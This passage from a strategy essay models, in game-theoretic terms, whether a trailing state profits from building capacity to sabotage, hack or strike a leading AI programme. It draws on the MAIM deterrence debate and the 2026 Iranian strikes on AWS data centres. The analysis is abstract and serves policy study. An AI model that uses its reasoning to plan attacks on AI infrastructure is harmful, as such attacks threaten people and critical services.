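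T would be that side if it lost 1 unit from an accidental attack and L lost 40. It would want malware that it could reliably remove after a deal, since a risk that continued afterwards would put no further pressure on L and would reduce what there was to share. Herrera and colleagues take the size of the risk as given, so they don't explain how a government could create a small chance of disaster and keep it small.

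### Sabotage and escalation when talks may fail

Nash's bargainers always reach a deal, but real talks can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. Suppose T thinks its sabotage has an 80% chance of success, and L thinks the chance is 20%. T calculates that it is entitled to 21.5 units, while L will leave it only 9.5. If each insists on its own figure, the demands are incompatible and T must carry out its threat.

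Let β be the chance that talks break down. With probability 1 − β, T collects the improved settlement. With probability β, it carries out the attack and loses c. Its expected gain from building the capacity is

(1 − β)(D − c)/2 − βc − k

The formula assumes that the attack works and that breakdown is equally likely whether or not T arms. It is equivalent to (D − c)/2 − k − β(D + c)/2. One percentage point of breakdown risk therefore hurts T exactly as much as one percentage point of accident risk.

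T could instead threaten to escalate to open war. Escalation would do more damage to L than sabotage (D = 60), but T would lose 35 units, leaving it with −33. The figure is negative because a war would destroy cities, trade and other things T already has, as well as its share of the gains from AI. Both capabilities take 5 units to build.

| | Sabotage | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to L (D) | 40 | 60 |
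| Self-harm (c) | 1 | 35 |
| T's settlement before cost | 25.5 | 18.5 |
| Net gain if talks never fail | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Net gain if talks fail 20% of the time | 10.4 | −2 |
| Breakdown risk at which the gain is zero | 71% | 16% |

Both investments produce a gain if talks are certain to succeed, although the more destructive one gains less. With a 20% chance of breakdown, sabotage still gains 10.4 units, but escalation loses 2. The final row gives the chance of breakdown at which the gain is zero, β = (D − c − 2k)/(D + c). Escalation is also far more sensitive to the chance that the investment works. Even if talks never failed, it would need to work at least 75% of the time to break even.

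If a deal is certain, an additional unit of self-harm is worthwhile for T only if the threat would also do more than one additional unit of damage to L. If talks fail with probability β, the additional damage must exceed (1 + β)/(1 − β) units, which is 1.5 when β is 20%. The risk of failure therefore favours precise attacks that would provoke limited retaliation over larger ones that would hurt both sides.

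A state that already has the means to escalate gains more from threatening to do so, because it doesn't have to build them first. At a breakdown risk of 20%, the threat is worth 3 units to a T that already has the weapons, while a T that built them for this purpose would lose 2. A trailing power with an old nuclear arsenal might be in the first position. Even for a state that already has the weapons, the threat becomes counterproductive once the risk exceeds about 26%.

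Arming may itself make breakdown more likely. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) models two bargainers who can each try to impose a settlement by force, where each privately knows its own cost of doing so. If both are risk-neutral, talks never fail when the division expected from force is the same as the one from ordinary bargaining. As those two divisions move apart, the chance of failure stays the same or rises. Force in Powell's model can win the entire prize, which sabotage can't, so his result applies to T only loosely. It is still a reason to doubt that β stays fixed while T builds a weapon of uncertain power.

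If arming raised β from zero to 20%, T would also put its original deal at risk. That deal was worth only 4 units more to T than no deal, so the extra loss would be 0.8 units. This loss is smaller for a state that expects to gain less from an agreement. With it included, T would gain 9.6 units from sabotage and lose 2.8 from escalation.

Self-harm could be an even greater handicap when many parties are involved. Kohlberg and Neyman extended Nash's solution to any number of players and applied it to a regulator whose approval a large population needs to produce anything. The regulator's power to refuse is worth about a quarter of the total output. If refusing would bring the regulator a punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output, that value is multiplied by (1 − c)². A larger punishment weakens the threat and also reduces the number of possible coalitions in which the regulator would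 gain by making it.

In the escalation example, carrying out the threat would do T 58% as much harm as it does L. Between two parties, the threat therefore has 42% of the value it would have if it did T no harm. By Kohlberg and Neyman's formula for a large group, it would have only 17%. For a trailing power that threatened a leader and its many allies, the figure might fall between the two.

### Would L concede that much?

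The investment rule depends on L giving up half a unit for each unit of net harm. People in laboratory experiments usually concede less. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), people divided a sum of money, with randomly drawn disagreement payoffs for each side. They responded to changes in these payoffs only about half as strongly as theory predicts. When each made a single demand, as in Nash's game, raising a bargainer's disagreement payoff by one unit increased what that bargainer received by about 0.2 units instead of the predicted 0.5. When the bargainers could exchange offers freely, the increase was about 0.3.

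With a response of 0.3, the sabotage capability would raise T's share by 11.7 units and leave a profit of 6.7. The last unit of spending would be worthwhile only if it added more than 3.3 units of net harm, up from two. With a response of 0.2, the profit falls to 2.8, and escalation only breaks even.

Much of the weak response seems to come from the appeal of a 50–50 split. In Anbarci and Feltovich's (2017) *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, students earned their disagreement payoffs by converting letters into numbers, then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of cases, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half the money, so that bargainer would have lost by accepting an equal split. Bargainers used their positions about as fully as theory predicts only in those cases, and only when they could exchange offers freely.

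L starts in that strong position, with a fallback of 90 out of 100. Sabotage that did 40 units of damage would leave it with 50, exactly at the boundary. If T could do slightly more damage, L would prefer an equal split to a breakdown, and the appeal of an equal split might then bring T far more than the formula predicts. At 50 units of damage, for instance, the formula gives T 30.5, while an equal split would give it 50. But this extrapolates a long way from an experiment with students, whose fallback was money they had earned rather than a power to hurt the other side. A government might resist a threat even if it would have conceded as much to a rival with an ordinary market advantage.

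Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, raise a deeper objection. They argue that the power that would decide a conflict should also decide how the parties share the gains from avoiding it. In their example, two siblings dispute an inheritance of ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven and leave two for one sibling and one for the other. Nash's solution splits the seven equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. In Esteban and Sákovics's solution, the siblings first agree to take the amounts they would each get from a fight. They then face a smaller dispute over the remaining seven euros, which they would expect to resolve in the same proportions. Repeating this until nothing is left to dispute gives them 6.67 and 3.33.

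The same reasoning would make T's investment a mistake. With fallbacks of 90 for L and 2 for T, T would receive about 2.2 units out of 100. With the sabotage capability, the fallbacks would fall to 50 and 1, and T would receive about 2.0. A threat would help T only if it reduced L's fallback by a larger percentage than T's own, but sabotage reduces L's by 44% and T's by 50%. Even if an attack left T's fallback at 2, T's share would rise only to about 3.8, a gain of about 1.6 units from an investment of 5.

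These figures assume that a fight over a smaller stake does proportionally less damage, and that both sides keep to each partial agreement. In the first step, T would have to accept that 50 of L's units were safe from attack and bargain only over the rest. A state whose leverage is its ability to wreck L's programme has little reason to give that up for 1 unit. Nash's rule seems the better guide if T can keep the entire programme at risk until the two sides settle everything. If they settle issue by issue, and whatever they have already agreed is protected, T's leverage could be much smaller.

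### Harm or catching up

T could spend the same money on chips, power stations and researchers. Suppose this raises its own fallback by g units and the joint total by h units, perhaps because T's scientists would contribute something to a shared project that L's could not. Both increases count in T's favour, and its net gain is

(g + h)/2 − k

If T spent 5 units on catching up, and this added 8 units to its fallback and 4 to the joint total, T would come out 1 unit ahead. The sabotage capability leaves it 14.5 units ahead. For catching up to do as well, g + h would have to be at least 39, which is a very large improvement for a state whose fallback is 2.

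Catching up looks more favorable if the two states are competing for a single prize, because each percentage point T adds to its own chance of winning comes off L's chance. T's fallback rises and L's falls by the same amount, so T gains a full unit in the settlement instead of half. Catching up then matches the sabotage capability when g reaches 19.5.

A risk of breakdown also favours catching up. If talks fail, T keeps the whole of g, whereas with spoiler capacity it only has to pay for an attack. The expected gain from catching up without the single-prize effect is

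(1 − β)(g + h)/2 + βg − k

With a 20% breakdown risk and no effect on the joint total, g must be about 26 to match sabotage, down from 39. Spoiler capacity yields nothing without a bargain, so if T expects no serious negotiations, any progress in its own AI is worth more than a capacity for harm that costs the same.

But catching up can also reduce the joint total. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In its account, the frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. If T's haste makes a disaster with its own AI more likely, h is negative, and a unit of progress may gain T less than half a unit in the settlement.

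The capacity to do harm is therefore the better investment for a state so far behind that money buys it little progress, as long as it expects to bargain and could attack without losing much itself. Rajan and Zingales (1995), in *The Tyranny of Inequality*, reached a related conclusion about parties that cannot write contracts covering every aspect of their relationship. Cooperation suffers most when one party has relatively poor opportunities to produce, and Rajan and Zingales think this may explain why inefficient parties have so much influence. In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, making a gun means giving up the output that the worker would otherwise have produced. A state with few competitive AI laboratories gives up less by assigning its programmers to sabotage.

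By this logic, Russia has more reason than China to invest in spoiler capacity. A country only months behind may gain more from extra computing power, particularly if L and T are competing for a single prize. It also has valuable data centres that L could attack in return, so its c would probably be higher.

Most states would spend on both harm and catching up. T should divide its budget so that the last unit spent on harm adds as much to D − c as the last unit spent on catching up adds to g + h. If neither adds more than two, T should spend the money on something else.

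### When the same hackers can do both

The choice is harder to identify in cyber operations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, describes a sequence in which intelligence agencies first spy on a rival's AI projects and so learn what to target. Insiders or hackers then covertly sabotage those projects, and open hostilities come last.

The espionage can also help T catch up, for instance if its agents copy research or model weights. A single investment then brings both kinds of gain, for a net gain of (D − c + g + h)/2 − k. Suppose that access to L's networks requires an investment of 5 units, and would add 6 units of net harm and 6 to T's own fallback. Either use alone would bring T 3 units, a net loss of 2. Together they would bring 6, a net gain of 1.

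A government could acquire substantial spoiler capacity as a by-product of espionage, without deciding to invest in it. An intelligence service that has already entered a laboratory's network to steal its research might need only a little extra money to prepare an attack. If that cost half a unit and added 10 units of net harm, T would gain 4.5.

However, T cannot fully exploit its access for both theft and threats at once, because theft works best in secret and a threat wins no concessions unless L knows about it. If T shows L how it got in, L can fix the vulnerability, and T loses both its source of secrets and its threat. T might instead demonstrate its skill on a less important target and keep its best access hidden. L would then have to guess how much damage T could do, and guessing too high or too low makes incompatible demands more likely.

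*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage requires enough sabotage capability and enough visibility into a rival's projects, and it treats both as things states can increase. A state that wants a share of the proceeds also needs both, because it cannot credibly threaten a project it cannot find. Part of k therefore goes to ordinary intelligence work, which T would also want if it were only trying to catch up. If L finds an intruder in its network, it may be unable to tell whether T is preparing sabotage or trying to catch up.

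## How much harm could a trailing state do to a leading AI programme?

The investment rule depends on the damage D that an attack by the trailing power T would do to the leading power L, the harm c that T itself would suffer, and the chance q that the attack would work. Nobody has measured these for an attack on a frontier AI programme, meaning one that builds the most capable systems. The evidence is a debate among strategists about whether sabotage could stop such a programme, and one real case, Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf in 2026.

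The earlier sabotage example assumed that an attack would make L lose 40 of the 90 units it would have without a deal. T could recover its investment of 5 units with much less damage. If T lost 1 unit by using the capability, success were certain and talks never failed, the damage D would have to exceed 11 units, about an eighth of L's 90.

### The case that sabotage is easy

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, starts from the fear that one state might gain sole control of superintelligence, leaving its rivals at its mercy. If the state lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that rivals expecting either outcome would try to disable the project before it was finished.

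The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state sabotages any project it considers an unacceptable risk, without waiting to be attacked. Rivals who expect this have less reason to start such a project.

The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest action to the most severe:

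1. Spying on AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage, including theft of model weights and hidden interference that leaves a finished system weaker than it should be.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang refer to the "relative ease" of espionage and sabotage, and think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons why AI programmes are vulnerable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block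 them for months or years.

These are good reasons to think AI projects are exposed, but they don't amount to an estimate of D or q. An intruder who easily gets into a laboratory may still do little lasting harm.

MAIM comes closest to Nash's model where the paper suggests that a state could threaten sabotage to make a rival open its data centres to inspectors. T would then be refraining from sabotage in return for something, as in a bargain, although it would receive information rather than a share of the proceeds.

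### Delay is not denial

A state can deter a rival's project by denial, convincing the rival that the project would fail, or by punishment, threatening harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. The covert rungs of the MAIM ladder rely on denial. *Refining MAIM*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series of personal views, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a frontier project. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Their hardware is also spread across sites and operators, so they might contain an attack before it reached most machines.

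The essay's historical example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The attack succeeded, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack on L's programme destroyed 11% of its 90 units, D would be 9.9 and T would lose about half a unit on its investment. But the share of machines destroyed is a poor measure of lost value, since a programme might replace the machines quickly or depend heavily on the few it lost.

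The essay's author has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which people play the US and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides, but the author has not yet seen sabotage, or even physical strikes, halt AI development in an exercise. This is weak evidence about real attacks, because players can only discover what the exercise's designers allow.

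If a state expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance, the threat of delay may not deter it. MAIM would then have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to David Abecassis, say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that raced ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They doubt that any state would persist whatever the consequences. These are reasons to expect a slower and more cautious race, but they don't show that sabotage could stop a determined programme.

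T can gain by threatening only to delay L's programme, because a delay also lowers L's disagreement payoff. The size of the reduction depends on how much L loses by finishing late. Suppose AI brings steady benefits and a year's delay would deprive L of 3% of its 90 units. A six-month delay would then lower L's payoff by only 1.35 units. If carrying out the attack lowered T's own payoff by 1 unit, the threat would raise T's settlement by less than 0.2 units, far too little to justify investing in the capability.

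The same delay could be worth much more in a race whose winner takes nearly everything. Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag range from four to 14 months, so a six-month delay might or might not erase L's lead. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it would. L and T could then each expect 46 units, half of the 92 they would have between them without a deal. Allowing for that chance, L's expected fallback drops from 90 to 79, while T's rises from 2 to 12 after subtracting 1 unit of self-harm. T's settlement rises from 6 to (100 + 12 − 79)/2 = 16.5, which leaves T with a net gain of 5.5 after paying for the capability.

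The value of sabotage therefore depends heavily on whether a few months could decide the race. Hendrycks and Khoja think they could, because they expect the decisive advance to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and improve so quickly that a small lead becomes overwhelming. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps instead, with faster progress in some fields than in others. If Mazarr is right, a delay would harm L less, so T could get less in return for refraining from sabotage.

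### Judging a rival's progress

To use sabotage as MAIM proposes, a state must recognise when a rival's project is becoming dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this would be very difficult. Satellites and trade records can reveal data centres and chips, but better algorithms leave few visible traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American policymakers said they were surprised.

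Arnold worries that a state might attack a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Spying to learn more could itself raise tensions.

Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, which everyone would recognise as an attack. A state could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a military response. The MIRI essay argues that the proposal to demand inspections is circular, because T would threaten sabotage to gain access to L's projects but might not know when to carry out the threat without that access.

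Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They consider an intelligence recursion a usable red line, meaning a threshold that would provoke sabotage. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

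T's task is easier if it wants a share of the proceeds than if it wants to enforce a limit. When seeking a share, T can open negotiations when it chooses and attack only if they fail, so it doesn't need to identify the exact moment when L's project becomes dangerous. But it still has to find the parts of the programme that matter and act before L becomes too strong to attack. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence first could block any strike its rival was planning.

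This possibility lowers q. Suppose T has a 70% chance of acting in time, and its attack has a 50% chance of success if it does. The overall chance of success is then 35%, and T's profit from the earlier sabotage capability falls from 4.5 units to 1.5.

### How much force would it take?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would make L halt its programme, even if L believed it. They argue that halting would leave L about as badly off as losing the programme to an attack, so L might as well carry on and hope to escape one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do to Abecassis, that MAIM could slow a race even if it failed to prevent it.

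The objection is strong if T demands a halt, but much weaker if T demands a share. In the sabotage example, L gives up 19.5 units to avoid losing 40, and it keeps its programme. The MIRI essay also describes offers to share AI's benefits, alongside threats, as a promising subject for research.

Mazarr's later essay restates another of the RAND objections, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to rebuild damaged data centres or move its training elsewhere. They think the attacker would also run a serious risk of nuclear war, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

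Hendrycks and Khoja respond to doubts that sabotage is feasible by arguing that frontier development depends on huge data centres and fragile supply chains, both of which conventional means could disrupt. They respond to the danger of war by arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, and that governments will come to see sabotage as self-defence. They don't discuss how many sites an attacker would have to hit.

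How much harm T could do depends on what it attacks. L might train its best model at a few very large sites, but once the model is finished, L can run copies in data centres around the world. Conventional strikes could therefore do far more harm to a project still in training than to an economy that already uses the results. T would have the most leverage before L finished the system whose proceeds they were negotiating over.

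Escalation could still appeal to a state with few alternatives. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Starting a war would harm Russia at least as much as it would harm other nuclear powers, but Russia's position without a war might be worse than theirs.

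### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States began bombing Iran, Iranian drones attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to the buildings, and firefighting caused water damage.

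Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. They were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Iran's Fars News Agency said the aim in Bahrain was to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities.

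Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into several zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that a region can survive the loss of one zone. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirati region, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

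Repairs were slow, and Iran struck the sites again in March and April. On 30 April, Amazon announced that recovery would take several more months (Slashdot, *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*). On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, the company said it could not restore its Bahrain region or the data held only in one of the three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon was still replacing the damaged infrastructure and had no date for a full return to service.

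Iran had therefore done severe and lasting damage to these sites with conventional weapons, but most of Amazon's customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again after a ceasefire collapsed in July. Its state media said cruise missiles had "destroyed" the site, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* found no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere.

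If L is the American AI programme as a whole, the attacks seem to have done it almost no measurable harm, even though they put one cloud region out of action for more than half a year. No account of the attacks mentions a lost or delayed training run. The sites mainly provided commercial cloud services, and Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, most of it on new infrastructure. The American armed forces ran some of their computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model, but neither they nor Amazon disclosed whether the strikes disrupted it.

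The result might have been different if the Gulf had hosted a frontier training project. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* puts the data-centre capacity of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states at 2.0 gigawatts. Kahn reports that the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, and Iran has since threatened Stargate too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that such a facility would concentrate so much value in one place that losing it could quickly become a strategic disadvantage. If L built there, nearby states would gain spoiler capacity without further investment, because they already own the drones.

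Iran's experience is a poor guide to how much T would harm itself by attacking data centres. Iran was already at war with the United States, so the attacks added relatively little to its losses. A T at peace would risk starting a war. Iran's targets were also close by and in third countries, whereas data centres in the American interior would be far harder to reach. Nor does the case show how much L would concede to prevent such an attack, since Iran struck as part of a war and did not offer to refrain in exchange for concessions.

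### Do AI hacking tools favour the leader?

A trailing power that cannot reach L's territory with drones may be able to reach it through computer networks. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that L has better tools for breaking into networks, and L can also use these tools to find weaknesses in its own networks.

The lag between the two sides gives L time to find and repair its flaws. If L's models can find a flaw in January and T's models can't find it until June, L has about six months to repair it. A well-organised L would then face only attacks it had had a chance to prepare for. T would do better attacking flaws that are slow to repair, or people, whom software updates don't protect.

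L may not use this time well. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and describes their security as shockingly lax. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a state that is far freer to watch its own citizens. Wildeford and Delaney believe China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, although they note that advances in cyber defence or offence could change this.

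T thus has weaker tools but an easier target. The tests were run on an undefended network, so they are poor evidence about which matters more. AI will probably help the leader more than T as automated repair becomes routine, but only if the leader's laboratories adopt such repair throughout their systems. Until then, T may be able to do serious damage even if its hacking ability lags by several months.

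### The display problem

A threat wins concessions only if L believes T can carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the United States might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff. T could try to prove its ability, but proving many capabilities would help L defend itself.

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long describe a similar choice between concealing a military capability to preserve its value in war and revealing it for political gain. The choice is hardest when the capability is secret access to L's networks or laboratories, because L can cut off that access once it knows about it.

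Suppose T has a cyber capability that would do 40 units of damage to L and 1 unit to T itself. T keeps it secret, and L thinks there is a 20% chance that it exists. If L concedes in proportion to this belief, it treats the threat as an expected loss of 8 units, and T's settlement rises by (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5. If T instead reveals the capability and L repairs most of the weakness, so that the expected damage falls to 4 units, T gains only 1.5. Secrecy is better for T here, but either way T would gain less than it put in if it had invested 5 units.

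T should reveal the capability only if the share of the damage that would survive L's repairs is larger than the probability L already assigns to T having the capability. The threat counts for less if the attack might fail. If the attack works half the time and L thinks there is a 50% chance that T has it, the threat counts in the bargain for a quarter of the attack's full damage, which is slightly too little for T to break even.

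This problem is smaller for missiles and drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that states cannot currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, so T could test one in public and still be able to use it later. But L could respond by moving its work. Iran's first strikes caused widespread outages, while its later attack on the emptied Bahrain site apparently caused none. A physical threat may therefore also lose value once demonstrated, although moving a large training project would be much harder than restoring a bank's data from a backup.

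The same paper argues that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, or a rival might misread a limited attack as the start of a war. Yet it also recommends developing attacks that leave few signs of intrusion. Hendrycks and Khoja partly resolve this tension by arguing that deterrence can work even if the victim doesn't know who attacked it. A developer that expects an attack to make its project fail has less reason to start, whoever the attacker is.

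A bargain requires attribution. If L suspects that any of three states could wreck its programme, it has little reason to make concessions to one of them without some assurance that this would reduce the danger. T must show that it has the capability and can refrain from using it. Showing this would make T an obvious suspect if anything later went wrong, so carrying out the threat would harm T more than it would harm an anonymous saboteur. The 1 unit of self-harm assumed in the sabotage example is therefore probably too low.

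General skill may be easier to display than a particular weapon. When Z.ai or Moonshot releases a capable model, American officials can test it and estimate what China's hackers might do with it. They learn that T is a dangerous opponent, but not which of their networks it has entered. L could then reasonably make concessions without knowing the details of the threat. But L could also use the tests to improve its defences, so this kind of display can weaken T's threat too.

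### Rating the options

The evidence permits a rough comparison of the forms of spoiler capacity, but not precise figures for any of them. The table separates conventional strikes from nuclear threats because they differ so much in self-harm. Reliability is the chance that an attack would do the intended damage, and visibility is how well T could prove its capability without losing it. The ratings for physical sabotage are the least certain, since there is no public case of covert physical sabotage against a frontier AI project.

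| | Damage to L (D) | Self-harm (c) | Reliability (q) | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sabotage | Low to moderate; higher if it blocks the supply of chips | Low if anonymous, moderate once L knows who is responsible | Uncertain | Low: L can search for agents |
| Cyber operations | Probably a delay; high only if months decide the race | Low to moderate, with some risk of severe retaliation | Uncertain, and lower if L repairs flaws quickly | Low for a particular attack, moderate for general skill |
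| Conventional strikes | High for a single site, low for a dispersed programme | High for a state at peace | High against nearby sites, low against hundreds of distant ones | High, though L can move its work |
| Nuclear threats | Extreme, and far beyond AI | Extreme | High if T attacks, but L may doubt that it would | High |

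## How would the leading power answer?

The sabotage capability looks profitable for T partly because L has so far done nothing about it. It costs T 5 units and would do 40 units of damage. It raises T's share of the settlement from 6 units to 25.5 and lowers L's from 94 to 74.5. L therefore stands to lose 19.5 units and has good reason to respond. It can protect its programme, threaten T in return, pay T not to build the capability, or attack before T has finished it.

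### Protecting the programme

L saves half a unit for each unit of damage it prevents, so spending another unit on defence is worthwhile if it reduces D by more than two units. If L spent 5 units and halved the damage to 20, T's settlement would fall to 15.5. L would keep 79.5 units after paying for the defence, 5 more than if it had done nothing, but T would still make a profit of 4.5.

Defence can be worth more to L if it comes before T builds the capability. Suppose L could cut D to 10 by spending 16 units. If T already has the capability, this saves L only 15 units, so L loses 1 unit overall. If T hasn't built it yet, T can see that building would now cost 5 units and bring in only 4.5, so it doesn't build. L then avoids the whole concession of 19.5 units and comes out 3.5 ahead after paying for the defence.

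T may have other weapons, though, such as a threat to escalate to open war. In the earlier comparison, that threat also cost 5 units and raised T's settlement to 18.5. Better security at data centres does little to limit the damage of a war, so if T switched to escalation, the 16 units L spent on security would have saved it only 7, and T would have a far more dangerous weapon. T has less reason to switch if talks might fail, because escalation loses it money once the risk of breakdown exceeds 16%.

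Some defences also conflict with each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that keeping spies out of a superintelligence project would probably require extreme centralisation, which would make the project more vulnerable to a single military attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its whole AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and to prepare countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.) If L could recover from any attack within weeks, T would have little to bargain with, even if it could destroy individual sites.

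L can also reduce its dependence on other countries. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are critical to the AI supply chain and could delay a superpower's programme by withholding supplies. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), superpowers would probably develop domestic supply chains within a handful of years. A country with this kind of spoiler capacity should therefore bargain early.

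### Threatening T in return

Suppose L can threaten to do 15 units of harm to T while losing 3 itself. If talks failed and both sides carried out their threats, L would have 47 units and T would have −14. An agreement would save 67 units, which they would split equally, so T would get 19.5 and L 80.5. The counter-threat moves 6 units from T to L, half of the 12-unit difference between the harm it would do to T and the harm it would do to L.

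The effect of L's threat on T's decision to build depends on when L would use it. If L would only retaliate for an attack, an unarmed T still settles for 6 units, and T's net gain from building falls from 14.5 units to 8.5. But L might use the same threat against an unarmed T, for instance by threatening to cut off its trade unless it accepted a smaller share. An unarmed T would then settle for nothing and an armed T for 19.5 units. L would be richer in either case, but after the 5-unit cost, T would still gain 14.5 units by building, the same as without L's threat.

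If L wants to discourage the investment, it should therefore threaten only retaliation. In Nash's model, however, L has no reason to hold back a threat that would hurt T more than it would hurt L. Retaliation would also have to be severe, doing at least 29 units more harm to T than to L, to remove T's profit completely.

T's AI programme is a poor target for such a threat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a state with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development and build a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. But T has only 2 units of AI benefits to lose if it would otherwise go its own way, so a threat of 15 units must extend to its wider economy or its security. A trailing power only a few months behind has more AI benefits to lose, so it is easier to threaten.

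### Paying T not to build

Building the capability would leave T with 20.5 units after costs and L with 74.5, and waste the other 5. Both could do better if L paid T not to build. Without the capability, T would get 6 units and L would get 94, so T prefers any payment above 14.5 to building, and L prefers any payment below 19.5 to facing the capability. At the midpoint of that range, L would pay 17 units, leaving T with 23 and L with 77.

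The political scientist William Spaniel (2019) studied bargains of this kind over nuclear weapons in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*. In his model, a rising state can pay to build the weapons, which would reduce a declining state's influence. The two bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end. If the weapons cost too much, the rising state doesn't build them and the declining state need not offer anything. If the declining state can credibly threaten preventive war, the rising state doesn't build them either. If building would be worth the cost and the declining state would not attack, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts.

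The option to build can therefore win concessions before the rising state has spent anything. Spaniel argues that such a deal can hold even though the rising state has no weapons to punish a declining state that stops making concessions. The rising state would start building, and the declining state would lose its share of the savings.

L could pay T in instalments not to build the capability. Suppose that the 100 units arrive evenly over ten years, and that T can build the capability at any time for 5 units and then use it to extract 1.95 units a year from L. L could offer T that amount each year for as long as T didn't build. After about seven and a half years, too little would remain to bargain over for T to recover the cost of building, and L could stop paying. By then L would have paid 14.5 units, the least T would accept. A single payment at the start would be riskier for L, because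 T could take the money and then build anyway.

To explain why some states still build nuclear weapons, one has to explain why bargaining failed, concludes Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's short summary of his argument. Uncertainty is one possible reason. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the announcement of a talk by Spaniel, explains that a state unsure of its rival's ability may make the best offer available and still sometimes have it rejected.

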